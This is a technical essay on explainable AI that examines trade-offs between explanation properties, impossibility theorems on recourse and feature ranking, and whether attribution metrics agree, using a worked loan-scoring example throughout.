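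An analyst can still look for the best compromise. Income's gradient is 4 for the applicant at (1, 1, 1) and 3 for the applicant at (1, 0, 1). Suppose the analyst reports e₁ and e₂ instead, and gives equal weight to squared errors and to the squared difference between the two scores. The best values minimise

(e₁ − 4)² + (e₂ − 3)² + (e₁ − e₂)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2e₁ − e₂ = 4 and 2e₂ − e₁ = 3, so e₁ is 11/3 and e₂ is 10/3. The total penalty is then 1/3, compared with 1 for the exact gradient and 1/2 for reporting 3.5 to both applicants.

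This conflict arises only if continuity means that the explanation never changes. Continuity usually requires only that similar inputs get similar explanations, and the lender's gradient never changes faster than the input does. An analyst who accepts that rate of change can report the exact gradient without violating continuity.

A limit on how fast an explanation can change, such as the one in Sengupta and colleagues' first axiom, can still conflict with correctness where the model's output jumps. At the lender's approval threshold, a correct list of how much the output drops when each feature is removed jumps along with the decision, which violates any such limit. Nauta and colleagues' definition of continuity avoids this conflict because it compares only inputs that the model treats alike.

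### Setting the balance directly

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, turn this kind of compromise into an explanation method. Their Property Optimized Explanations minimise a weighted sum of four penalties, and the user sets the weights. The first penalty is for departing from the gradient, and the second is for differences between the explanations of different inputs. The third is for a lack of *smoothness*, which occurs when similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, get different scores. The fourth is for complexity, measured by the sum of the scores' absolute values.

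These four properties were chosen because no explanation can satisfy them all perfectly unless the model's gradient is constant. Under the formulas used to measure them, even a constant gradient isn't enough, because only an explanation made entirely of zeros has a complexity of 0. The gradient (3, 2, 0), for example, has a complexity of 5. All four penalties can therefore reach zero together only for a model whose output never changes.

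The complexity formula itself also creates some of the conflict. Suppose an analyst wants a simpler version of the gradient (4, 3, 0). If complexity has a weight of 2, the best explanation is (3, 2, 0), which keeps the same two features but understates both. With a weight of 6, it is (1, 0, 0), which drops savings but also cuts income to a quarter of its true score. A penalty on the number of features with nonzero scores could have dropped savings and left income at 4. Tadesse and colleagues prefer the sum of absolute values because it is easier to optimise.

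The meaning of a weight also depends on the formula. Their penalty for differences between inputs counts every pair of inputs twice, so equal weights would give the two applicants 3.6 and 3.4 instead of 11/3 and 10/3.

If the analyst has all the inputs in advance, finding the best explanations is a standard optimisation problem. It is harder when applications arrive one at a time, because the best explanation for one applicant depends on the explanations for similar applicants, which depend on others in turn. Tadesse and colleagues show that Gaussian process regression can still balance correctness, continuity and smoothness. This statistical method fits a smooth function to noisy observations, which here are the model's gradients at a set of reference inputs. With an image classifier and 1,000 photographs, the total penalty approached the best achievable value as they added reference images.

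They also compared their method with others, including SmoothGrad, on simple mathematical functions. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. On a cubic function, more noise made its explanations less faithful but no more stable, although users often expect noise to make them more stable and less faithful. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over normally distributed noise with standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². The noise therefore moves every explanation away from the gradient by the same amount and leaves the differences between explanations unchanged. For the exponential function, averaging multiplies every gradient by the same number above 1, which makes the explanations both less faithful and further apart.

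Two other methods gave more control or better compromises, but not both. One searches for the best weighted average of existing explanations, so its results are limited by those explanations. The other uses a genetic algorithm to produce a random collection of compromises, which often left gaps in the range of trade-offs. Property Optimized Explanations covered the whole range for most functions. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers scored every method by the penalties that this one minimises. The result shows that a user can choose a point on the trade-off, but not that the resulting explanation helps anyone or would do well on other metrics for the same properties.

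### When stability costs correctness

SmoothGrad's results on the cubic and exponential functions complicate a more general finding by Tan and Tian (2023). *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* proves that the stability of an explanation depends on the stability of the model. If the model is stable, its explanations can be stable without becoming less faithful. If it isn't, averaging the model's outputs over nearby inputs makes explanations more stable but can make them less faithful. The paper proves that SmoothGrad faces this trade-off and reports supporting evidence for six explanation methods on four types of network. But the gain in stability can't hold for every model and every measure, because on the cubic function averaging reduces faithfulness without improving stability.

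Whether stability trades off against faithfulness depends just as much on how faithfulness is measured. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces MeTFA, a procedure for making attributions more stable. MeTFA slightly reduced the faithfulness of some methods on traditional metrics, but greatly increased faithfulness on "robust" versions of those metrics, which the same paper proposed. The second result is weak evidence that the trade-off has gone, because a metric designed to reward robust features will favour a procedure designed to find them.

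Tan and Tian's theorem also suggests changing the model instead of the explanation. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) does this by training models so that an attacker can't easily change which features rank highest. Explanations of these models scored about as well as or better than explanations of other models on three faithfulness metrics. A lender could use this approach before deploying a model, but an auditor couldn't, because a faithful explanation of the retrained model may be false for the model that has been refusing applicants.

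### How short a complete explanation can be

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that four things are incompatible: a complex environment, an AI that performs well in it, a short explanation, and complete faithfulness. The proof uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Leaving out small terms, the result is

prediction error + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the environment

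where the error is the average logarithm of the AI's perplexity, which is high when the AI predicts badly.

The intuition comes from data compression. An AI that predicts its environment well can compress records of that environment, and so can anyone with a completely faithful explanation of the AI. The explanation and corrections for the AI's bad predictions therefore describe the environment, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest possible description. Better notation can't lower this minimum, called the Kolmogorov complexity, because it already allows for the most efficient notation.

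This conflict between properties is real, but it depends on a very demanding definition of a "completely faithful" explanation, which must let a reader compute the probability of every output to any desired precision. In Co-12's terms, that is full output-completeness rather than correctness. The theorem doesn't rule out a short explanation such as "Income raises your score," which is true of the lender's model. Most applicants don't need complete faithfulness, but an engineer who wants a full replacement for the model does, and has to accept a long explanation or a worse model.

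### Advice that never jumps

Refused applicants often want *recourse*, meaning a change they could make that would improve the outcome. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that, for some models, no attribution method can always provide recourse and also be continuous. The theorem has these premises:

- The user can change their features by at most some fixed distance. The theorem also covers users who can change only a few features or move only in certain directions.
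- What the user gains depends only on the model's output before and after the change. Some output leaves the user dissatisfied, and a move to some other output would satisfy them.
- The possible inputs include a straight line, longer than the fixed distance, along which the user can move.
- The explanation gives one number per feature. Whenever the user can reach a satisfactory input, these numbers must point in the direction of one.
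- The explanation never jumps: as two inputs get closer together, so do their explanations.

The fourth premise requires little. The explanation can point towards any satisfactory input, its numbers can be on any scale, and if the user has no way to succeed, it can be anything. Even so, for at least one continuous model, these conditions cannot all be met.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the proof with the model x². Suppose a bank earns most from large savers and large borrowers, so it scores each customer by the square of their balance, x. Each customer wants to raise their score by at least 0.5 and can change their balance by at most 1. A customer with a balance below −0.25 can succeed only by borrowing more, and one with a balance above 0.25 only by saving more. Anyone in between can do either.

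The explanation is a single number, negative for "borrow" and positive for "save". It must be negative for customers below −0.25 and positive for those above 0.25, so if it never jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between. But zero gives no direction, even though every customer in that range has two good options.

Unlike the conflict at the lender's threshold, this one remains even if continuity applies only to inputs that the model treats alike, because balances of −0.01 and 0.01 get exactly the same score. A different measure of distance between explanations wouldn't help either, since any ordinary measure would show the jump. Continuity conflicts here with context, the Co-12 property that concerns the user's needs and includes recourse. It doesn't conflict with correctness, since SmoothGrad returns 2x for this model, which is the true gradient and never jumps. At a balance of zero, SmoothGrad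 correctly shows that a tiny change would have almost no effect, but the customer needs to know about larger changes.

A test on photographs produced the same failure. The model accepted a profile picture if the person and the background differed enough in average brightness. For one rejected picture, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of zero, although the user could have succeeded by darkening the background. When the researchers specified which pixels belonged to the person, LIME gave every pixel a large positive score. A user who followed those scores would have brightened the whole picture and left the contrast unchanged.

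The theorem establishes this conflict for some models, not all. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that a method can provide recourse without jumps if the acceptable inputs form a *convex* set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The method points to the nearest acceptable input. The lender's formula meets the convexity condition when income and savings can't be negative, because the lender approves anyone for whom (a + 2)(b + 3) is at least 11.

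A small change to the lender's rule can bring the conflict back. Suppose the lender instead requires the larger of income and savings to be at least 1, and applicants can raise only one of them, by at most 0.5. An applicant at (0.51, 0.49) can succeed only by raising income, and one at (0.49, 0.51) only by raising savings. The explanation has to switch between income and savings at (0.5, 0.5), and it can't switch gradually without passing through zero.

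The easiest premise to drop is that the explanation offers only one direction. The bank could tell customers with balances near zero that they can either save or borrow. Fokkema and colleagues suggest offering such sets of options because they make continuity easier to satisfy. The list would still gain or lose an option as the balance changed, but customers with almost identical balances would no longer get opposite advice. The bank could also describe its model with a more abstract feature, such as the size of the balance regardless of sign, and let the customer choose the direction.

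The alternatives are less attractive. Restricting the bank to linear models would work, but a single squared term can bring the conflict back. The bank could accept a jump at a balance of exactly zero, since few customers will have that balance, but many may be so close to it that a small change reverses their advice. If the explanation has to give a single direction, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and give up continuity. That is the right choice for an applicant, because advice that changes smoothly is no use if it doesn't work. An auditor who isn't seeking advice can give up recourse instead.

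A 2024 theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, which also concerns recourse, covers methods whose scores add up to the change in output and are linear, meaning that the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties, so the properties are compatible. Having both doesn't guarantee useful advice, because for sufficiently flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

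### Ranking features that carry the same information

Features are *collinear* when they are strongly correlated, so that a model can use one in place of another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features by importance can have these three qualities:

- *Faithful*: if a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
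- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties.

"Complete" here does not refer to how much of the model an explanation covers. "Stable" refers to retraining rather than similar inputs, so it is a form of consistency, not continuity.

The only other premise is that training can produce models that rank two features in opposite orders, which Caraker and colleagues call the *Rashomon property*. Suppose every customer's postcode has the same value as their income. Training might then produce 3a + 2b + ab, which uses income, or 3c + 2b + bc, which uses the postcode and is equally accurate. A complete ranking must put one of these two features ahead of the other. If income is ahead, stability requires that order for both models, but the order is unfaithful to the second model. If the postcode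 is ahead, the ranking is unfaithful to the first model for the same reason.

The proof doesn't need completeness. A ranking faithful to the first model puts income above the postcode, and one faithful to the second puts the postcode above income, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. Allowing ties doesn't solve this, because a tie matches neither model's order. The three-way choice appears only under a weaker kind of faithfulness, in which a ranking must never contradict a model but may leave two features unordered. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker standard when they count a tie as perfectly faithful.

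Caraker and colleagues recommend using ties to get around the problem. Their method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds, averages each feature's importance over the models, and reports features as tied when the differences are too small to trust. The applicant's Shapley values for income, savings and postcode are (3.5, 2.5, 0) in the model that uses income and (0, 2.5, 3.5) in the model that uses the postcode, so the average is (1.75, 2.5, 1.75). Income and postcode now tie, as intended, but savings comes first, although neither model ranks it first. Caraker and colleagues also suggest reporting a total for each correlated group. This fixes the problem, since income and postcode together get 3.5, more than the 2.5 for savings.

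Which premise to give up depends on what the reader wants to explain. An economist studying borrowers can accept ties in the feature ranking, because the data can't show which of two interchangeable features matters. An auditor of a deployed model should give up stability across retraining and rank the features for that model alone. For debugging a deployed system, Caraker and colleagues likewise recommend explaining the single model, with a warning about instability.

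A lender might also avoid the Rashomon property itself by removing one of the correlated features, but this changes the model and may discard useful information. Fixing the training procedure helps only partly. When Caraker and colleagues removed all randomness from the training of XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, 50 runs on the same data gave identical rankings. When they instead gave each run a different 80% of the data, 45 pairs of features became unstable.

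To see how often models disagree about which of two correlated features matters more, researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

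The problem is clearly common, but 68% isn't the safe lower bound that Caraker and colleagues say it is. One unstable pair is enough to count against a dataset, and large datasets have many pairs. By their calculation, a pair on which only 5% of models truly disagree has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. A dataset with 30 independent pairs like that would have about a 90% chance of at least one crossing it.

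Correlation alone isn't enough to make a ranking unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour cells with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in 2%. In data from the company Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

Averaging can also require many models. For the most unstable pair in the cancer data, averages of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. The disagreement fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had only 50, so any two averages of 50 different models would have used the same models and matched automatically. Their formula suggests this pair needs about 120 models.

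Caraker and colleagues checked their mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The central theorem needs only the Rashomon property. Their numerical predictions also rely on assumptions about how models divide credit between correlated features. The Lean proofs show that the predictions follow from those assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that XGBoost will use one of them 5.26 times as often as the other. The measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The researchers say such predictions are correct only to an order of magnitude, so a lender should measure instability on its own models instead of calculating it from the correlation.

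The theorem matters most to lenders when they tell applicants why they were refused. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would have received different main reasons depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging gave every applicant a stable main reason, and Caraker and colleagues consider the result suitable for the notices US law requires. But only one model refused the applicant, and the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored. If that model used salary and ignored bonuses, a notice that named both because they tied in the average would be stable but would wrongly cite bonuses.

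## Whether metrics for the same property agree

Two metrics for the same property can give opposite results, and so can a single metric. Infidelity ranks S last of the four attributions or gives it a perfect score, depending on which features the analyst removes. A paper could present either result as evidence about correctness, so anyone comparing explanation methods needs to know how far to trust the metrics.

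### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which psychologists use to assess mental tests, distinguishes a measure's *reliability*, which is how consistent its results are, from its *validity*, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. A measure has to be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough. For example, someone who scored explanations by counting the letters in their feature names would get the same result every time without learning anything about the model.

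A metric's validity is harder to test than its reliability, which researchers can test directly, for example by repeating a measurement. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that nobody can establish validity without the true explanation, which is generally unavailable for a neural network. In their example, a network classifies digits pasted onto photographs. One faithfulness metric ranks the plain gradient first of three explanation methods and another ranks it last, with no true explanation available to show which ranking is correct.

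Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence. Metrics of the same property should agree with each other (*convergent validity*), and should do so more than they agree with metrics of other properties (*divergent validity*).

### Saliency metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied these ideas to heatmaps. They used four attribution methods, and an edge detector for comparison, to explain a network that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy. Their first metric was single deletion, applied to pixels and scored by correlation. The second was the average fall in output as they removed up to 100 pixels in order of score. They removed pixels both from the highest score down, where a large fall is good, and from the lowest score up, where a small fall is good.

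They first checked whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order on every image. For this they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easier to rank consistently than the real methods. Under the same conditions, the single-pixel correlation had an alpha of 0.04.

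Alpha can be low even when the metric is valid. The recipe behind R credits the whole score to income. For the applicant at (1, 0, 1), who scores 3, it returns (3, 0, 0), which is correct. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), it wrongly leaves out savings. A valid metric should therefore rank this recipe differently for the two applicants, and alpha can't distinguish such real differences from noise. But a low alpha does support Tomsett and colleagues' practical conclusion that a method's average score is a poor guide to how well it will explain the next image.

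They also checked whether the metrics agreed. Across the methods, the single-pixel correlation and the highest-first metric had rank correlations between 0.00 and 0.34. The highest-first and lowest-first versions had correlations between 0.11 and 0.77, but even 0.77 may indicate disagreement. In the lowest-first version, a small fall in the network's confidence is good. Unless the researchers reversed that version's sign, which they don't mention, a positive correlation means that heatmaps that did well on one version tended to do badly on the other. This could happen if the network loses confidence in some images whichever pixels are removed.

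The two versions also ranked the methods in opposite orders. The edge detector was among the best when removal started with the lowest scores. Tomsett and colleagues trace part of the reversal to negative scores, which some methods give to pixels that count against the predicted class. Starting with the lowest scores removes these pixels before unimportant ones.

Even a small change to one metric, replacing the removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, gave results that correlated with the originals at only 0.57 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and they present their results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

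*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies similar checks to newer metrics. One check, which Tomsett and colleagues also used, requires images that score high under one explanation method to score high under the others. This requirement is doubtful because a metric can meet it while measuring little about the explanations. If the score depends mainly on how easily the network loses confidence in an image, all the methods' scores will rise and fall together.

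### Measures for concepts

Li and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested their own measures of faithfulness and readability. They took 100 concepts from the neurons of a small language model and 100 from a sparse autoencoder. They computed each measure twice, compared its results across subsets of the data, and required a reliability of 0.9 on both tests. Four measures failed. Three varied too much between subsets, and the fourth, which has a language model guess a concept's activity from a written description, gave different results when repeated.

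Three people rated the concepts' readability from 1 to 5, so the validity of automatic readability measures could be tested against their judgments. The best measure of how readable a concept's inputs are had a rank correlation of 0.70 with these ratings, and the best measure for outputs had a correlation of 0.80.

Faithfulness had no such standard, so Li and colleagues put the correlations between all the remaining measures in a *multitrait-multimethod table*, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. It shows whether measures agree because they measure the same property or because they use the same procedure. The faithfulness measures correlated with each other at about 0.5 on average, but with the readability measures at only 0.0 to 0.3. This is the desired pattern, but some of the agreement came from shared procedure, since faithfulness measures agreed more when they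 altered the concept or compared the outputs in the same way.

How to interpret a correlation also depends on how researchers define a property. In the table, measures of input readability and output readability had correlations below 0.15. Li and colleagues treat these as two different aspects, so they count the low correlation as evidence of divergent validity. If they had treated readability as a single property, the same result would have counted as a failure of convergent validity.

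### Twenty metrics and seventeen methods

The largest comparison of metrics so far is LATEC, a benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, 6 robustness and 3 complexity. It tests them on several network designs and nine datasets of images, 3D scans and point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations.

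Klein and colleagues converted the scores to ranks, then measured how much the metrics for one property disagreed about a method's rank. They used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers, to check whether the ranks were significantly less spread out than random ones. On images, they were in a large majority of cases for three methods, including Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model. For four others, including DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on the input with its activity on a baseline, the ranks were significantly less spread out in only about 27% of cases.

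The significance threshold was 10%, so random ranks would pass about 10% of the time, and 27% is not much higher. But failing the test doesn't prove that the ranks are random, because with three to eleven metrics per property, the test could easily miss moderate agreement.

Ten of the 11 faithfulness metrics ranked Kernel SHAP 11th or lower on images, so a researcher could reject it with some confidence. But DeepLIFT ranked 2nd on deletion and 14th on ROAD, even though both tests remove the highest-scoring pixels and differ mainly in how they fill the gaps. The metrics disagreed about as much on every dataset and network design, so one unusual dataset or design doesn't explain the disagreement.

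Metrics can also agree with each other and still be misleading. The three complexity metrics agreed closely, but they ranked GradCAM and similar methods among the most complex, with GradCAM itself averaging 12th. Klein and colleagues found this counter-intuitive because these heatmaps looked more localised and less noisy to them than the others. The metrics agree because all three treat each pixel separately, so they count a large compact patch as more complex than a few scattered dots. They are reliable, and may be valid measures of size, but they are poor measures of how hard a heatmap is to read. That last judgement rests on how the heatmaps looked to the researchers, not on a test with users.

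On 3D scans, three faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods in exactly the same order, which is largely the order in which the table lists them. This agreement looks more like a result of tied or missing scores than evidence that the metrics are valid.

More recent results show more agreement. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics on models that read documents using their text, layout and appearance. Across eight datasets and four models, they found moderate to strong correlations among several faithfulness metrics and among several complexity metrics. They judged two metrics unreliable: a version of infidelity that uses a noisy baseline, and monotonicity, which checks whether the model's output grows as features are added in order of importance.

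Part of this agreement may come from shared settings. Saifullah and colleagues grouped the scores into whole words and image patches before computing the metrics. They also tested combinations of baselines for text, layout and image, to limit the problem of unfamiliar inputs. These sensible steps remove some of the differences that produce conflicting results elsewhere, but metrics that share a baseline can also share its faults. The most faithful method overall was Occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records the change in output. Many faithfulness metrics do nearly the same thing, so this result is circular in the same way as Q's perfect score on single deletion.

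### Explanations known to be right or wrong

Correlations between metrics can't show which of them is right. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tried to obtain explanations known to be correct by using decision trees, which anyone can read. They trained a tree on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, with labels calculated from the number of each shape. For each of 2,000 other images, the explanation listed the pixels that the tree had checked on the way to its prediction. They argued that every metric should give these explanations a perfect score because the explanations came directly from the tree.

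| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

The first two metrics correlate the scores with changes in the output when features are removed. One removes random groups of features, and the other removes individual parts. Region Perturbation measures how far the output falls as the highest-scoring regions are removed. The researchers conclude that none of these metrics is reliable enough for real use.

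That conclusion is too strong, because even a good metric wouldn't necessarily give a correct explanation a perfect score. Region Perturbation depends on how far the output can fall. If a prediction of 0.3 falls to 0, the score can't reach 1, however good the explanation. The tree may also have checked a background pixel that was already black. If the metric "removes" that pixel by making it black, nothing changes, and the explanation gets a lower score for including it, even though the tree did use it.

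The pixel weights are a further problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues based them on how well each check sorts the training data, as measured by impurity. Suppose a lender's tree checks income and then savings, and approves only applicants who have both. If all four combinations are equally common, the income check reduces the variance of the outcomes by 0.0625 and the savings check by 0.125, so savings would get twice the weight of income. But removing either feature reverses an approval, so the model's output drops equally. Including a zero for postcode, which the tree does not use, the correlation between the weights (1, 2, 0) and the drops (1, 1, 0) is 0.87. A score of 0.79 on the black background could therefore reflect a mismatch between two reasonable meanings of importance.

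The fall from 0.79 to 0.30 on textured backgrounds is stronger evidence of a fault. The researchers built the explanations in the same way, but blacking out part of a textured image is more likely to create an input unlike the training data. Region Perturbation, however, hardly changed.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared nine real explanation methods with three dummies: random noise, an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the centre of every image. The dummies do not use the classifier, so a faithfulness metric should rank them all badly. None of the faithfulness metrics did so consistently across two networks for ImageNet photographs and one for smaller images. Two ranked random noise well on one type of network, and another ranked the central spot best or worst depending on the dataset.

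Some of these dummy explanations are better guesses than they seem. Photographers often put their subject in the middle, so a central spot may cover pixels that influence the network, and edges often matter too. The good ranking for random noise is harder to justify. It probably arises because removing scattered pixels makes the whole image look unnatural, which can confuse a network more than removing one solid patch.

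Stassin and colleagues also used Kendall's τ to measure how similarly pairs of metrics ranked the methods. τ is the share of method pairs that both metrics put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Property | Metrics compared | Kendall's τ in the three experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Sparseness and entropy | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Robustness | Maximum and average sensitivity | 0.88 to 1.00 |
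| Randomisation | Scrambling the weights and changing the class explained | 0.53 to 0.76 |
| Faithfulness | All pairs | No pair significantly correlated in all three |

Maximum and average sensitivity are computed from the same samples of neighbouring inputs, so their agreement is unsurprising. Metrics agree least on faithfulness, the property for which agreement would be most valuable. Changing the baseline could also change the ranking of methods under a single faithfulness metric. For two of the metrics, some pairs of baselines gave rankings with a τ below 0.2.

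### Broken metrics or several qualities

The metrics may disagree because some of them are broken, or because a property such as correctness contains several qualities and each metric measures a different one. The loan model shows how the second could happen. The table gives scores on three correctness metrics for P, then for P with faults introduced one at a time. Infidelity is averaged over all seven combinations of removed features.

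| Change to P | Scores | Correlation with drops (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.5, 2.5, 0) | 0.999 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Every score doubled | (7, 5, 0) | 0.999 | 5 | 14 |
| One point given to postcode | (3.5, 2.5, 1) | 0.99 | 5 | 0.43 |
| Income and savings swapped | (2.5, 3.5, 0) | 0.87 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Savings left out | (3.5, 0, 0) | 0.69 | 5 or 7 | 4.43 |

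The doubled explanation ties for first on two metrics and comes last on infidelity. Only infidelity checks the actual sizes of the scores, so the disagreement does not mean that any metric is broken. Deletion area does not detect the false point for postcode. "Correctness" covers all these faults, so a researcher who reports only deletion area has tested just one part of it.

The same approach could show which of the two readings is right for larger models. An experimenter would start with a model whose reasoning is known and a correct explanation of that reasoning, add one fault at a time to the explanation in increasing amounts, and compute every metric with several baselines. If correctness contains several qualities, each metric's score should worsen steadily as certain faults grow and stay the same as others do, and metrics that respond to the same faults should agree. A broken metric's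 score would not worsen steadily with any fault, or would change more with the baseline than with the fault.

Neither of the tests with known answers does this. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used one supposedly perfect explanation for each image, which can show whether a metric fails to give that explanation the top score, but not whether it gives worse explanations lower scores. The dummy explanations are wrong in many ways at once. The audit of SAEBench on a synthetic model comes closer, but it concerns sparse autoencoders, not attributions.

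Each reading is probably right, but about different metrics. In LATEC, one method based on attention (the weights a network uses to combine parts of its input) ranked first of 17 on three faithfulness metrics for images and last on a fourth, called sufficiency. That version of sufficiency checks whether images with similar heatmaps get the same prediction. This is a different property from whether removing pixels changes the output, so giving it a different name would remove the apparent contradiction.

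Disagreement between baselines fits the first reading better. Few people who want to know what a network relied on care whether an experimenter erases it with black or white. If that choice changes the ranking of the methods, their question remains unanswered, even if each ranking is correct for its own baseline.

### Choosing settings to favour a method

Metrics that depend on their settings are also open to manipulation. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how someone could make a favoured method win by choosing ordinary-looking settings. They compared *Saliency* (the size of the gradient), *LRP* (which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer) and Kernel SHAP. They scored each method by the area under its deletion curve, where lower is better. On handwritten digits, LRP came last with 25.19 when they replaced pixels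 with random noise, but first with 19.31 when they blurred the pixels instead.

They then took settings from published papers and searched all 18 combinations of three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three ways of replacing pixels, and whether to put the scores on a common scale. For each method, they looked for the combination that gave it the greatest advantage over the other methods. The table shows the results for 500 chest X-rays.

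| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Choosing the right settings could make any of the methods score best. The settings that favored LRP doubled its score, and higher scores are worse, but they raised the other methods' scores by more. Every setting has precedents in the literature, so a reader who saw only one row of the results would have no reason to suspect that the settings had been chosen to favor one method.

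The manipulation didn't always succeed. On ImageNet, Saliency had the best score in every row, although the search reduced its lead over Kernel SHAP from about 4 points to less than half a point. Some of the winning margins on X-rays are small enough to be noise. Manipulation is mostly a risk for faithfulness metrics, which have at least three settings, while localization metrics usually have one or none.

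Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks explanation methods under every combination of settings and averages the ranks, so that a method can't win because of one convenient choice. But someone still has to decide which settings to include, the amount of computation grows quickly as settings are added, and the result depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Averaging also gives bad settings the same weight as good ones.

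Their own results need checking before anyone relies on them. For ImageNet, they report that LRP had an average rank of 0.26 with no variation between settings. With three methods, each rank can only be 0, 0.33 or 0.67, so an average of 0.26 without variation is impossible. An easier protection would be for researchers to publish their settings before running a comparison and then report results for several baselines, as Stassin and colleagues recommend.

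### Testing and documenting metrics

Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus to test the metrics themselves. The true explanation is unavailable, so MetaQuantus checks for two kinds of failure that researchers can detect without it. A metric has poor *noise resilience* if its scores shift more than slightly when a change to the input or model leaves the prediction the same. It has poor *adversary reactivity* if its scores don't shift clearly after a disruptive change, such as randomising the model.

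Both requirements are reasonable, but a metric can meet them and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose someone used entropy to measure correctness. P's entropy is 0.68, and a tiny change to the applicant's income would barely affect it. Scrambling the lender's formula to a + 4b + 2ab, as in the earlier example, would change the entropy to 0.60. Entropy is therefore steady under small changes and responds to a large one, yet it measures only how evenly an explanation spreads the credit.

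Tests of the metrics themselves also conflict. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that MetaQuantus rated Pixel Flipping, a form of the deletion test, best of ten faithfulness metrics, though not perfect. But in the study by Stassin and colleagues, Pixel Flipping was one of two metrics that ranked random noise highly. A metric can therefore be the most stable of those tested and still give a high score to an explanation that contains no information, so researchers need tests with known answers as well as tests of reliability.

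The XAI Evaluation Card, which Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed in May 2026, is a form for recording what such tests find. Whoever introduces a metric would fill in 12 fields:

| Section | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name; properties measured; whether the evaluation involves computation alone, lay people or experts |
| Scope and context | Type of model, data and explanation; assumptions |
| Implementation and validation | Available code; evidence of validity; gaming risk; known failures |
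| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics; what to do when they disagree; limitations |

The *gaming risk* field describes how a method could get a good score without improving the property. In the completed example for the deletion test, the risk is that a method could choose pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so that the network's confidence collapses even if those pixels mattered little to the prediction. The advice in the disagreement field is to prefer deletion over insertion when the purpose is to find features that the model needs, for example in a safety audit. These fields would have helped with several of the conflicts above. Tomsett and colleagues similarly asked developers in 2019 to compare new metrics with old ones and to work out how someone might trick them.

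The example also shows that the form lacks a field for whether a high or low score is good. Correlated features can make the area under the deletion curve high despite a good explanation, because the model's output stays high while a correlated feature remains. The example's warning incorrectly describes the area as "artificially low despite a good explanation", an error that such a field might have prevented.

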